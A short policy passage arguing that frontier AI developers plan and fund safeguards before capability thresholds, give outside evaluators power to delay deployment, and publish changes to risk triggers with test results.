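A frontier developer already has staff for privacy, fairness and ordinary security, so it has little reason to delay severe-risk work until those areas are mature. It should have a written plan for the safeguards it will need at the next capability threshold, with a budget and people assigned, and start building any that would take longer to finish than the warning it expects to get. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard, as with control of systems more capable than people, the developer should set aside researchers to work on it and agree in advance on what it will not train or deploy if they don't find a solution.

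Outside evaluators should be able to delay internal use as well as public release. The developer should publish every change to a trigger, along with its latest test results under both the old trigger and the new one. Readers could then see whether a model would have met the old trigger.

A developer can write specifications, reserve security staff and publish changes to its triggers even if its rivals do not. But a pause is easier to sustain if the law also binds its rivals.
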